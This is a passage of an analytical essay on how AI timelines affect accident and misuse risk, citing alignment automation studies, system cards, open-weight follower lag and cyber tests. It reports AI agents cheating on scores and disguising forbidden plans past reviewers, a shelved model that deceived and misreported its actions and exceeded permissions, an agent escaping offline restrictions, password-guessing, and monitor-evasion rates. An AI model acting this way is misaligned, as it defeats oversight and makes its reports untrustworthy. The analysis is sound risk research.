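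The researchers scored each method on three to five standard tests, or benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. A model that started at 40 out of 100 and reached 70 would have closed half of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. Since a geometric mean multiplies the fractions together, a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. The rules forbade the agents to copy good behaviour from a stronger model, and excluded any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

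Anthropic reported that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The agents also beat the 28 human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven failures the humans worked on, the agents overtook the best human proposal, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, whereas the researchers received $150. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was partly due to luck because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores. The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception,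 the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20 per cent, but Anthropic put the agents' best method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and these agents did no better than those that chose their own. A lack of human ideas therefore doesn't seem to hold the agents back, at least on problems with a clear score.

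In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The best attempt used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than developers normally need.

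This result is impressive, but it does not show that weak systems can keep much stronger ones safe. The two models were nearly equal in general capability, scoring 156 and 158 on one index. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements survive heavy training on other tasks, which developers use to make models more capable.

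The agents' speed depended on short experiments. Chen and colleagues expect that harder faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each method needed three days of observation, five agents would take 90 days to test 150 methods. With 150 agents it would take three days, but no agent could learn from another's result. In one trial on sycophancy, the researchers removed the forum where the agents shared their findings, and the share of the gap closed fell from 23 to 17 per cent. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence. Still, automated research also seems to have steps that must be done in order, and if those steps take days, more agents will not shorten them.

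### Research that is hard to check

A benchmark showed the agents whether each method had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research has no such test. The researchers, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next one is safe. They worry that the evidence will look convincing but be wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

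Capability researchers can mostly test their work directly, by training a model, measuring how well it performs and adjusting the training. Safety researchers cannot put a powerful model in charge of something dangerous and wait to see whether it acts against them. They have to study substitutes, such as answers to test questions or signals inside the model, and judge how well these predict what the model would do in that position. Human judgement on such questions is often poor. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Physicists gave up the idea only after the experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. In alignment, an equally confident mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone had corrected the mistake.

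Evidence from different tests is also hard to combine. Suppose three tests each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8 per cent (0.2³) if they fail independently, but could be as high as 20 per cent if they share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents doing research to share more blind spots than human researchers do, because the agents may be copies of one model. They also expect the agents' remaining mistakes to be unusually hard to find, since developers train agents to produce work that human judges approve of.

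AI agents sometimes cheat even when the scoring is clear. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in a few it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The researchers excluded all 39 attempts and noted that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Current models also seem better at the kind of work that speeds up capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran before the model's release in September 2026. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but it fell short of experts at writing up open-ended research and judging conceptual arguments, the tasks that needed the most judgement. By July, Anthropic had also noticed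 that AI was speeding up the company's engineering more than its research judgement, and had not doubled its overall pace of progress.

Automation helps safety only if it speeds up safety research more than capability research. If AI makes capability research a times as fast and safety research b times as fast, each step towards advanced AI comes with b/a times as much safety work as before. For example, suppose the last stretch would have taken two years, but AI makes capability research four times as fast and safety research twice as fast. The stretch would then take six months and include one year's worth of safety work instead of two. Accident risk would rise even though safety researchers were working twice as fast.

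For automated safety research to keep pace, b would have to be at least as large as a, including on problems without a benchmark. One test would be to hide faults in models and ask agents to estimate how safe each model is. The agents would have to be right about as often as they claimed to be, even on kinds of fault that were new to them. The time from discovering a new fault to repairing it permanently would also have to shrink as fast as the time between generations of models. The studies so far show fast progress on known faults, which is only part of what is needed.

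### Whether newer models are safer

If safety work were keeping up, more capable models should be at least as safe as the models they replace. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) rated the risk of serious harm from misaligned actions by the company's models as "very low", but higher than before Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had described in April. Anthropic's own automated audit found Opus 5 to be the best-aligned model it had made, but there were exceptions, such as when an unfinished version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

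In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". It explained in the Mythos 5.1 card that it had become less certain after disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. The rating was still "low" on 22 September, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

The risk label therefore changed between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 because Anthropic had learned that its tests could miss more than it thought, and the change isn't evidence that the later model behaves worse. If advanced AI had arrived in July, the company would have gone into the transition believing that the risk was very low. Anthropic corrected that belief a few weeks later, which counts in favour of A1, but doing so didn't fix any model. The size of the change is also unclear, because "very low" and "low" are not probabilities.

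Anthropic could still be missing something. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), where it changed the rating, the company says severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. One critic of the "very low" rating for the earlier Opus 4.8 had already objected that AI judges did much of the assessing and were very similar to one another, which again raises the problem of shared blind spots.

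Monitoring allows a more direct comparison of safety and capability, because the monitor has to improve along with the model it watches. Anthropic measured how often a model could complete a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded 15 per cent of the time against the monitor Anthropic was using in the spring. Against a stronger monitor in September, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9 per cent with it. Anthropic concluded that the new model was not significantly better at evading its oversight than the old one. On these figures, monitoring roughly kept pace with capability, but only because Anthropic had replaced the earlier monitor.

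OpenAI had a clearer setback when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The decision became public on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it would also continue a project without asking permission and use outside tools when that was unsafe.

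The same model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up when a task becomes difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. Users want an agent to get round obstacles but also to recognise when an obstacle is there on purpose, and training for persistence can apparently weaken that second ability.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, had argued a few months earlier that alignment techniques were improving but capabilities were improving faster, so risk was rising. GPT-6.1 Astra fits that description. Opus 5 fits it less well, since it was both more capable and better behaved than Opus 4.8, at least in the company's audit, while Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse than Opus 5. In other words, the models' behaviour doesn't improve or worsen steadily with capability. What has risen more consistently is the harm that a badly behaved model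 could do, and a model with fewer faults can still be riskier if each fault matters more.

The tests also go out of date. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks and could rule out dangerous research ability if a model failed them. Opus 5 exceeded the best human thresholds on all but two, so the tasks can no longer rule out that ability. Safety researchers have to spend some of their time replacing tests like these before they can learn anything new, and they have to do it more often when capabilities improve faster.

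### If alignment is easy, or hopeless

The arrival date of advanced AI would hardly affect accident risk if alignment were so easy that researchers would solve it in any case, or so hard that a few more years wouldn't help.

Suppose alignment still needs D years of work, and somebody brings forward the arrival of advanced AI from T years away to T − x. The change causes researchers to fail only if D lies between T − x and T. If D is smaller, they still finish in time, and if it is larger, they would have failed anyway. The added chance of failure is P(T − x < D ≤ T). For example, someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is easy and a 40 per cent chance that it is hopeless has 10 per cent left for the cases in between. If all of those fall within the lost years, the earlier date adds ten percentage points to the risk. The formula assumes that unfinished work is useless.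 If partial progress helps, the lost time matters in more cases.

There is some evidence that alignment is easy. Sonnet 5 needed only 60 hours and a couple of thousand examples to come close to the result of Anthropic's full alignment training, and Opus 5 did better than its predecessors on the company's audit. But if alignment were easy, careful developers would rarely be surprised, stronger models would need no more safety work than weaker ones, and tests would already have found the faults that appeared in use. Companies that spent little on safety would have about as few accidents as those that spent a lot. The misbehaviour that Anthropic's audits missed is evidence against this view, as is GPT-6.1 Astra, which came from a company with plenty of money and staff.

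Bowkis and colleagues provide more support for the pessimists. They think that solutions for systems far beyond human ability may depend on arguments no human can follow, and that researchers have made very little progress in training agents to do research that people can't easily check. The hopeless view is right only if further years of work would leave the error rate on such research about where it is now. It is too early to conclude that, because even the field's experienced members have worked in it for an average of only 2.5 years.

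Even if alignment is hopeless, more time may be useful. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between developers failing to find a solution and wrongly believing they have found one. Developers who know they have failed can decide not to build the system. With less time, developers are more likely to have some promising results and no clear refutation, and to go ahead. So the arrival date would be irrelevant only if developers would build the system regardless of what they learned.

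### Who gets the extra time

Developers might use the extra time in a longer timeline to make their systems more capable. If that work succeeds, advanced AI arrives sooner and the extra time disappears, so this objection makes more sense when progress stalls for technical reasons. A company that has fallen behind its plans may then move people and computing power from safety to capabilities to catch up, so that a longer timeline includes little more safety work than a short one. A1 would still be true, since it concerns the amount of safety work, not the number of years.

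Much of the benefit of at least one recent delay at OpenAI presumably went to safety, because the company could not use the time to train the same models further. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training got around the restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and it stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Mint reports that OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place. The company had reason to be careful, since its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

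GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI will investigate why the model became worse at keeping within its limits, and will keep refining it in the meantime. Some of that work will serve both commercial and safety purposes, since customers will pay more for an agent that finishes difficult tasks and reports honestly on what it did.

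Showing that extra time goes to capabilities would require evidence that the share of staff and computing power a company devotes to safety stays the same or falls when it delays a release. A simpler check would be to compare versions of a model. If OpenAI's next version of Astra is even more persistent but exceeds its authority just as often, the delay will have improved the product but left the risk of accidents the same or higher.

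## Why more time could mean more misuse, and when it would not

A longer timeline gives more time to safety researchers, but also to criminals, terrorists and hostile spies. According to the misuse half of the claim, more of these people would get capable systems and learn to use them well (M2), their growing number and skill would make serious harm more likely (M1), and the arrival of advanced AI would end or at least reduce the danger (M3). There is good evidence for most of M2, patchy evidence for M1, and the least evidence for M3, which the conclusion depends on most.

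### How a capability spreads

Hardly any malicious group could afford to train a leading AI model, but the price of matching last year's model keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance each year. The "performance effect" is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets better performance each year.

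In their model, a developer spends i dollars on training, the hardware turns those dollars into f_h(i) computations, and the training method turns the computations into performance, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a. As both improve, a small group with a fixed budget will eventually reach a level of performance that once only the leaders could reach, but by then the leaders have usually reached a higher level.

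Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better methods halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these rates halve the cost of reaching that accuracy about every six and a half months, or divide it by about 160 over four years. Actual costs fell slightly faster. Training a model to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

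Estimates for language models vary widely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the computation needed for a given performance falls about threefold each year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that developers who were catching up needed 16 to 60 times less computation each year. Scher warns that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. A year later, on the same chips, matching it would cost about $33 million at the lower rate and between $1.7 million and $6.3 million at Scher's.

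The leading companies have stayed ahead partly by spending more and keeping their methods secret. But they can lose their lead on a particular ability if better models stop being more useful for it, as happened long ago with reading handwritten digits. Some dangerous abilities may not require a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3, developed by OpenAI the same year. If a small laboratory were the first to build a dangerous tool of that kind, no leading company would be ahead of it to give a warning.

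Most malicious users will never train a model, because they can use one that somebody else has trained. If they use a leading company's product, the company can watch for misuse and close their accounts. If a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, or a thief steals them and passes them on, nobody can monitor users or cut off their access. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can remove the safeguards from published, or open-weight, models and that developers cannot recall the copies. The number of people with access to a given ability therefore rises and doesn't fall again, much as M2 assumes.

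M2 also concerns skill, which is harder to measure. Practice has become cheap enough for someone to learn by trial and error over many attempts. AISI tests how well models attack a simulated company network. A long attempt cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, though DeepSeek got less far.

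### How far behind the followers are

The "follower lag" is the time between a leading developer reaching a capability and others being able to use it freely. Researchers usually estimate it by taking the best open-weight model and finding when a closed model, one whose parameters are private, first performed as well.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January at four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found in June that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, matched a version of GPT-5 from 3.4 months earlier.

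Indexes like these may make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. A comparison across 17 benchmarks found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten where they were private. The lag may be shorter on public questions because developers of open models train on them, or on very similar tasks. Leading companies do this too, but probably care less about benchmark scores because they have more paying customers to learn from.

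Misuse depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones in dangerous abilities, and that lag has been measured well only for computer attacks. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks and found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On a simulated network, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also warns against applying either figure to other abilities, such as biology.

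A month later, in July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a stronger open model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the newest closed models. CAISI is AISI's American counterpart. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores. On the simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in a web browser, the American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

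The length of the lag therefore depends on what counts as catching up. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The best closed models of April had completed it six and three times in ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). An open model took only about three months to complete the attack at all, but could not yet do so reliably. An attacker who can keep trying may not need reliability, unless the failures alert the victim.

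The American government's science adviser has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is weak at attacking computers, since Anthropic's safeguards block most answers on that subject. If so, followers who copy leading models this way would lag further behind on dangerous abilities than on ordinary ones. But the accusation is unproven, and the lag AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on short security tasks was no longer than Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag.

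All of these figures give the age of the closed models that open models can match now, but open models could take more or less time to match the newest closed models. AISI says its result does not predict when open models will repeat the large jump that closed models made in April.

### What the lag does to the window

If the misuse window lasts W months and followers take L months to catch up (the follower lag), they can use a dangerous capability for E = W − L months, or zero if L is greater than W. The table gives this exposure time for four window lengths.

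| Follower lag | Six-year window | Three-year window | One-year window | Three-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 36 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 months | 68 | 32 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 months | 65 | 29 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 months | 62 | 26 | 2 | 0 |

With a four-month lag, shortening the window from six years to three reduces exposure from 68 months to 32, a drop of slightly more than half. The lag hardly matters here because it is short compared with either window. If advanced AI is only a year away, the lag matters a great deal, and increasing it from four months to ten reduces exposure from eight months to two. Exposure reaches zero only if advanced AI arrives before the followers catch up.

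It is probably too late for that with computer attacks. The window may have opened in April 2026, when closed models first made their large jump, and no open model completed the same simulated attack even once until July. Someone could reasonably date the opening earlier or later, depending on how much help counts as serious. In biology, the window may not have opened yet, or it may have opened without anyone noticing.

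The formula covers one capability at a time, and a real window will contain several. Followers have 20 months to use an ability that the leaders reach two years before advanced AI, but they don't get one that the leaders reach three months before it until the window has closed. If progress is fastest at the end, as it would be if AI systems did most of the research, the most dangerous abilities would appear late, and many would appear in the last four months, too late for followers to get them within the window. This strengthens the case for a short last stretch, but only if M3 is true, since followers will presumably have advanced AI four months after the leaders.

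The lag also offers no protection against people who misuse the leaders' own products. L is zero for a spy who has an ordinary account and a way around the safeguards.

### What malicious actors have managed so far

M1 seems obvious, but it depends on how much capable systems add to what malicious people could already do.

The best experiment on this in biology found that language models helped novices less than many people had feared. In *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Between June and August 2025, both groups attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

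Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core of the work (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling these results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered the novices, or it may have more than doubled their chances.

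This is some evidence against M1, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. The trial suggests that language models' high scores on written biology tests overstate what a beginner can do with real equipment. But the models have improved a lot since then, and the participants had only one summer to learn to use them, whereas M2 is about what people might learn over years. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain either more or less than beginners from good advice.

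Computer attacks are different because a model can do the practical work itself. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, built with help from a security company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of their target in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

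Help Net Security also lists reasons not to take this as a measure of the danger to real companies. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were there to notice the intrusion, one important security feature was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, a skilled person guiding the model might do better than the model alone. AISI did not measure how much the models would help such a person, which is the quantity M1 depends on.

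If open models take four to seven months to match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, anyone will be able to download an equivalent between January and April 2027. People could then use its full abilities without the safeguards on OpenAI's public version.

Attackers have also used AI in real operations. Anthropic revealed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming agent, Claude Code, in what ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create 'High' Cyber Threats* (2025) calls a major AI-led spying operation. The group tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded with a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but the group could not leave it to work alone because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up.

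The attackers used a leading developer's product with no lag. The state-sponsored group was presumably capable before it had AI, so the case is stronger evidence for AI helping skilled attackers do more than for AI creating new attackers. It also shows an advantage of closed models, since Anthropic could see what the group was doing and stop it. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no developer could have seen or stopped it.

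The Jakarta Post reports more recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. A count of such attacks would be weak evidence for M1, because attackers now use AI for the same reasons as everyone else and many might have attacked anyway. More successful attacks by people who had never managed one before, or more damage by groups of the same size, would be better evidence.

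Even if M1 is true, the number of malicious groups may matter less than who they are. Suppose each of 10 groups has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent, and with 40 such groups it is about 3.9 per cent. But if there is also one well-funded group with a 5 per cent chance, going from 10 small groups to 40 raises the total only from about 5.9 per cent to 8.7 per cent. More time adds most to the danger when it brings in many people who could do enormous harm. The biology trial gives some reason to doubt that this has happened yet.

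### Defenders need time too

If advanced AI arrives later, attackers and defenders both get additional months. The argument that earlier arrival lowers misuse risk counts only the benefit to attackers, but hospitals, software companies and governments can use the same months to make attacks fail.

The follower lag is especially useful to defenders, because during it the most capable systems are still mostly held by people who can use them for defence. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to stop a dangerous ability from spreading at all will probably fail, and would require intrusive controls over computing. She thinks it is more realistic to treat the ability's first appearance at a leading company as a warning, and to prepare before everybody has it. AISI also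 describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

In *Societal adaptation to advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also expect capabilities to spread. They look for ways to reduce the harm at a given level of spread, by preventing harmful uses, defending against them, and repairing the damage. Without limiting what AI can do, a government worried about attacks on hospitals could prosecute people who sell stolen passwords, pay hospitals to replace old software, and require them to keep copies of patient records offline.

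Defenders can use AI as well. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help it fight back when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. A developer that stays ahead can also use its best model to search for software flaws before weaker models find them. But Pilz and colleagues point out that a defensive AI system might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, and that protecting people from AI-driven manipulation might mean reading their private messages. So defenders, unlike attackers, often need a law or a contract before they can use their AI systems.

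Four months isn't long for institutions like these. During the Covid pandemic, the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the regulator may have waited because it must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Waiting a month for one meeting would use up a quarter of a four-month buffer.

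Improving defences can reduce the misuse that a longer timeline adds without eliminating it. In the earlier illustration, 10 malicious groups can use dangerous systems in the first year of the window, 20 in the second and 40 in the third. If better defences cut the harm each group can do by two-thirds every year, the three years' harm is equivalent to that of 10, 6.7 and 4.4 groups facing first-year defences. The third year becomes the least dangerous instead of the most, and removing it cuts total harm by about a fifth instead of more than half.

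As long as attackers have any chance of success, another year adds some misuse risk, however good the defences are by then, so earlier arrival still avoids some risk. Adaptation can greatly reduce this benefit, but adaptation alone cannot make a longer timeline mean less misuse overall.

Slower progress might lengthen the follower lag, the time other developers take to catch up with the leading company. Suppose defenders need eight months to protect themselves after the leader first demonstrates a new kind of attack. If the lag is four months, attackers can use it for four months before the defences are ready. If AI progressed at half the speed and the lag grew to eight months, the defences would be ready when followers caught up. There would then be less misuse of this kind, even over the longer period.

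There is a little evidence that the lag depends on the pace of progress. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of security tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By the following February, according to Help Net Security, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The earlier lag of six to ten months was 0.75 to 1.25 doublings at the old rate, and the later lag of four to seven months is 0.85 to 1.5 doublings at the new one. So open models stayed roughly one doubling behind while the lag in months shrank. The comparison is loose because the two estimates of the doubling time cover overlapping periods. If it is right, speeding up AI shortens both the misuse window and the defenders' warning time.

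Alternatively, defences built during the window may still be needed after advanced AI arrives. If so, M3 is partly false and an early arrival wastes some of the preparation.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers both sides in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). On a long timeline, systems like today's would have years to spread through the economy before progress became very fast. More people could then try to make biological weapons and spread false information. But governments might also make better decisions, and defences against disease might improve. Forethought weakly expects this wider use to do more good than harm.

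It also accepts that the years before superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) carry a "state risk", which builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable. Two of its contributors guessed the chance of a catastrophe over the next century, mainly from war or biological weapons and excluding AI takeover and extreme concentration of power. They guessed 3 and 1.5 per cent if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 4 and 3 per cent for 2035, and 5 and 4.5 per cent for 2045.

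So both thought that longer timelines would bring more of these catastrophes, as the misuse half of the claim predicts, but that 18 more years would add only two or three percentage points. Neither could justify the numbers in detail. The numbers also come from comparing worlds where AI turns out to be easy to build with worlds where it turns out to be hard, and Forethought expects the later worlds to have slower takeoffs and better-prepared institutions. They are therefore poor estimates of the effect of bringing the date forward within one of those worlds. These guesses are consistent with the note's favourable view of wide use, because better government can be worth having even if it doesn't fully offset the added risk of an attack.

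### Whether advanced AI would end misuse

Defences take time to deploy, and followers catch up in the meantime. The usual argument for M3 is that systems better than any human expert would find every important software flaw, design vaccines within days and spot attackers early. Some of that may well happen, but people would still have to distribute the repairs, manufacture the vaccines and install the sensors.

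Suppose it takes D months after advanced AI arrives to build adequate defences, and followers get advanced AI of their own after L months. If D is longer than L, malicious people will have advanced AI for D − L months before the defences are ready. For example, if followers lag by four months and the defences take two years to build, that period lasts 20 months.

For software, four months may occasionally be enough, since a company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, though many organisations would be slow to install it. Defences against engineered diseases mostly have to be physical. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention ultraviolet lamps that clean indoor air, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems for tracking new pathogens. They estimate that high-tech factories now take one to three years to build, though they expect advanced AI and robots to shorten this eventually.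 Any defence that requires a new factory would therefore probably take longer than four months.

Meanwhile, attackers may have new weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. Their examples include engineered diseases that kill nearly everyone they infect and swarms of insect-sized drones, which they say are currently much cheaper to build than to protect against. They accept that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but they expect others to arise before it exists.

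The hardest case for M3 is one in which the safety work has succeeded. Suppose a careful company builds advanced AI first, and the system does exactly what the company intends. Four months later somebody else has a system almost as capable, and a small group uses it to design a pathogen. The careful company's AI may still be better, but that doesn't guarantee a cure. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model for predicting the behaviour of proteins might not easily find a treatment for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one had helped to create. Alignment would not have prevented the attack, and an earlier arrival would only have made it happen sooner.

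The company can run many more copies of its system than the attackers can, and it may keep improving the system, widening the gap after advanced AI arrives. These advantages would help most where the better system usually wins, as it might in finding software flaws, and least where an attacker needs to succeed only once and the defender has to protect everybody. The company could also try to prevent anyone else from building such a system, but that would require a degree of control over other people that is itself dangerous.

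These objections do not completely defeat the misuse half. If the world faces two dangerous years after advanced AI arrives, whatever the date, then an earlier arrival makes those years come sooner without adding to them, and it still removes some of the years before arrival. Followers would have dangerous abilities of some kind for W + D − L months. With two years of building and a four-month lag, that is 92 months for a six-year window and 56 for a three-year window. So M3 doesn't have to be true on the day advanced AI arrives, as long as the arrival starts a process that ends the danger in about the same time whenever it begins.

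But D probably depends on how much people did beforehand. A country that has already installed the lamps, trained the staff and passed the laws needs less time after advanced AI arrives than one that has only begun. If losing three years of preparation lengthened the building from two years to five, followers would again have dangerous abilities for 92 months and nothing would be gained.

A much shorter delay in building defences would cancel the advantage of the three-year window if the months after advanced AI arrives are more dangerous than the months before. Suppose malicious groups with advanced AI are three times as dangerous as groups with earlier systems, and followers have advanced AI for 20 of the dangerous months in both cases. If each of those 20 months counts as three, the six-year window totals 132 months (72 + 60) and the three-year window totals 96 (36 + 60). Another 12 months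 of building defences would cancel the difference of 36, because each of those months also counts as three. Whether losing three years of preparation would delay the defences by 12 months depends more on factories, regulators and hospitals than on AI.

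## The number of leading developers, races and seizures of power

The arrival date of advanced AI may also affect how many developers are close to building it. More developers could raise accident risk, because companies with close rivals may cut corners on safety. They could also raise misuse risk, because every extra developer has systems that somebody could steal, sell or use to seize power.

### Would an early arrival leave fewer rivals?

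In 2023 Altman expected a short timeline to make coordination easier, presumably because fewer companies would be able to build advanced AI. *Are short timelines actually bad?* made a similar argument about countries, giving the chance to avoid a race with China as a reason to speed up. If American companies finish while Chinese ones are still far behind, the American companies will have time to test their systems properly.

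Earlier arrival gives the leading developer a larger lead only if rivals are catching up. Suppose the nearest rival is two years behind and gains three months each year. If advanced AI arrives in four years, the leader will be one year ahead, but if it arrives in eight, the two will be level. If the rival always stays two years behind, the lead will be the same whenever advanced AI arrives.

By 2026 the leading AI developer had only a small lead. AISI estimated that a Chinese open-weight model was four to seven months behind the best closed models at computer attacks. This is an imprecise measure of the gap between the two countries, because Chinese companies may have better models than they publish, and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The lead among American companies is probably even shorter. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new leading models in September 2026, although release dates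 are a rough guide to who is ahead. An American company that builds advanced AI in the next few years will therefore probably have a close American rival, and perhaps a Chinese one some months behind.

The importance of a few months' lead in developing AGI depends on how long the leader can stay ahead. RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes two views. The first is that rivals will invest and imitate until the early advantage wears off, with the main uncertainty being how quickly. The second is that AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that would let the leader stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. If they are right, winning the race is worth less than people who favour racing suppose.

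It is also unclear whether China is racing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the American government has repeatedly loosened export limits on advanced chips, which suggests that it hasn't consistently been racing either. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that there is a race. Speeding up American development to get ahead of China could then lead China to race.

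### How rivals affect safety

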